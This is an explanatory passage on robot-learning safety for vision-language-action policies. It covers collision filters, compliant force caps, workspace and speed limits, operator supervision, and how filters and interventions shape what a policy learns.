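On the longest tasks, however, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues noticed that avoiding an obstacle could leave the arm higher than it had usually been in the VLA's training data, and the VLA then behaved erratically. RL with the filter on might fix this, because the VLA would practise from these positions, but they tested the filter only on an already trained VLA.

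### When the filter sees the wrong thing

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. Even so, 31% of attempts included a collision. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, and the detector sometimes misjudged the obstacle's position. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the 3D points to remove errors, which can make an obstacle seem smaller than it is. The proof covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things.

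A small error in position is enough to make the filter fail. If it places the vase 3 centimetres too far away, then with $\alpha = 2$ it still lets the robot move at 0.06 metres per second at the moment of contact, because it calculates that 3 centimetres are left. Engineers can add a margin of 3 centimetres, but the robot then can't reach anything close to the vase.

People are harder still to avoid, because they move and may appear without warning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that current systems often have no way to detect an unexpected person in the workspace. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, and in their videos it avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit. They leave fast-moving obstacles and whole-arm protection to future work.

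Looking more than one action ahead also helps. A robot might reach safely around a vase into a shelf and then be unable to pull its arm out without knocking the vase over. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) rank a frozen VLA's possible actions by how likely each is to leave a safe way to finish the task. On SafeVLA's benchmark, this lowered the measure of unsafe behavior by 1.9% to 57.5% across six settings, with little effect on task success.

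*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English et al., 2026) builds the safety constraints into flow matching instead of correcting single actions. On SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and succeeded in 81.6%. AEGIS had reached 77.9% and 68.1%, respectively, in a version where the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it. The improvement was largest on long tasks, where single-step corrections had caused the most trouble.

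A filter can also be a trained network. Zou and colleagues used RL in simulation to train one that adjusts the path and timing of a frozen VLA's movements, then ran it on a real robot without further training. The filter needs simplified descriptions of the obstacles and doesn't limit force.

### Compliant control

A filter that keeps the gripper away from objects is no help when the task is to push a plug into a socket. For these tasks, engineers limit how hard the robot can press. They use a compliant controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected the gripper to its target position:

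$$F = k_p\, e + k_d\, \dot{e}$$

Here $e$ is the distance from the gripper to the target, $k_p$ is the stiffness of the spring, and $k_d$ is the damping. If the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and an exploring policy sets a target 20 centimetres below the table surface, the gripper would press on the table with 100 newtons. If the controller never lets $e$ exceed 2 centimetres, the spring force can't exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy commands. The controller doesn't need a camera or a model of the table to do this.

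The cap doesn't limit every force. Damping adds force while the error is changing, and an arm that hits something at speed also transfers the momentum of its links. Even ten newtons can hurt someone when concentrated at the tip of a screwdriver.

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the cap on the distance between the gripper and its target belongs in the low-level controller, which runs 1,000 times per second, rather than in the policy, which runs 10 times per second. For a fragile circuit board, the cap might have to be as small as 0.2 millimetres. If the policy could move the target by only that much per action, the gripper would take 100 seconds to travel 20 centimetres. The low-level controller can apply the same cap at each of its 100 steps per action. In free space, the gripper keeps catching up with the target, so it can move up to 2 centimetres per action and cover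 the same distance in one second. When the gripper touches the board, it stops catching up, but the cap keeps the target within 0.2 millimetres of it, so the force stays small.

Engineers could use a softer spring instead, but the arm would be less accurate. At 500 newtons per metre, 5 newtons of friction already leaves the gripper a centimetre from its target. The cap also rules out some tasks, since a robot limited to 10 newtons can't open a drawer that needs 15.

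There is good practical evidence that controllers that cap position error protect delicate parts. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, the HIL-SERL paper, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one while a robot learned to insert memory and a solid-state drive into a computer motherboard. They report that training didn't damage the components and that the assembled computer started up. For fast tasks, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the policy commanded forces directly, so this cap didn't protect the robot.

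Newer systems use similar arrangements. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), the policy sends 10 commands per second through an admittance controller, which adjusts the robot's motion in response to force. Dong and colleagues send EXPO-FT's velocity commands at the same rate, and an operator can override any step within an action chunk. They also suggest updating the policy only after a whole episode or a batch of episodes when safety matters, which would let people test each new version before working next to it.

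### Workspace limits, speed limits and emergency stops

The simplest protection is a virtual box that the gripper may not leave. If the policy commands a position outside the box, the controller moves the target back to the nearest point inside. This keeps the gripper away from objects outside the box, such as a camera stand or the operator's chair, but the robot's elbow may still leave the box, and the gripper can still damage fragile objects inside it.

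Speed limits reduce the harm when something goes wrong. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second has four times the kinetic energy of one moving at 0.25, and it needs four times the distance to brake. Speed limits also make practice slower, although resets and computing often take more time than the movements.

Engineers can also have the robot stop automatically when a measurement passes a threshold. When scoring simulated rollouts, *Don't Run with Scissors* treats any object moving faster than 1 metre per second as unsafe, and a real controller could use a similar threshold to end a rollout. But stopping isn't always safe. For example, an arm that locks its brakes while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep the hand trapped.

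### A person watching the robot

An operator usually can't stop a collision that has already begun. If the gripper moves at 25 centimetres per second and the operator takes half a second to react, the gripper travels 12.5 centimetres in that time. The excessive forces in Fan and colleagues' tests typically lasted 200 milliseconds or less. Supervision works better when trouble develops slowly, for example when a robot carries a full cup towards the edge of a table. For the Jenga task, Luo, Xu and colleagues considered live corrections impractical, so they relied on 30 recorded demonstrations.

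Operators find it harder to stay attentive as the policy improves. With both HIL-SERL and EXPO-FT, they intervene often at first and much less by the end. They are then watching for rare events, which people do badly over long periods.

Operators step in at different moments, and even one operator may be inconsistent from hour to hour. *GAINS* (2026) treats interventions as an inconsistent signal and trains a critic to represent the uncertainty. It also reports the share of episodes that ended because the robot broke a safety constraint. If more real-robot studies reported this figure, the safety of their methods would be much easier to compare.

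*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a system for training a multi-fingered robot hand that uses past operator interventions to predict where the policy will soon need help. The robot could use such predictions to slow down before the operator reacts, but they can't account for kinds of danger in which nobody has yet intervened.

One person can watch several robots only if the robots can wait safely for help. Suppose each robot needs 10 seconds of help every two minutes on average, at random times. With four robots, the operator is busy with another robot 23% of the time that one needs help. With ten robots, this rises to 54%. A delay does little harm if the robot has dropped a block and stopped, but it could be serious if the robot is still moving towards someone. A laboratory that wants more robots per operator therefore needs automatic limits that work without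 the operator's attention.

### What the policy learns behind a filter

A safety filter changes what the policy learns as well as what the robot does. Suppose the policy commands the gripper to move straight through a glass to reach a plate. The filter steers the gripper around the glass, and the robot reaches the plate. If the training program records the policy's original command with the reward, training reinforces the command to move through the glass. The policy may then come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains.

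Off-policy methods can instead record the action that the robot actually carried out, treating the filter as an expert. The critic then learns the value of going around the glass. But it has no data on what would have happened otherwise, so it might still overrate the straight path. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction:

$$r'_t = r_t - \kappa\, \lVert a_t - a_t^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

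Here $a_t$ is the policy's command, $a_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the filtered command, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy then receives more reward if it avoids the glass without the filter's help. If $\kappa$ is too large, the policy may stay away from the glass even when the plate is right next to the glass.

A policy can depend on its safety filter without harm if engineers never switch the filter off. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually do as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards. The proof covers what a policy can achieve in the long run, not after 20 minutes of practice, and it doesn't help if the filter misjudges where the glass is.

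Human overrides cause a similar problem, but the operator is usually absent after training. If an operator repeatedly rescues a robot that is about to drop a cup, and the attempt then succeeds, the critic may learn to assign a high value to nearly dropping the cup. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against long interventions that lead to success, because these make the critic overestimate future rewards. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also criticises existing methods for treating every step of such an attempt alike, which gives credit to the wrong actions.

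*GAINS* tests whether a policy can work without help by counting any real-world attempt with an intervention as a failure. Testing a policy without its filter is riskier, so engineers would have to do it in simulation. On the real robot, they can record how often the filter changes an action. If that rate falls during practice while the robot keeps working close to obstacles, the policy is probably learning to avoid them itself.
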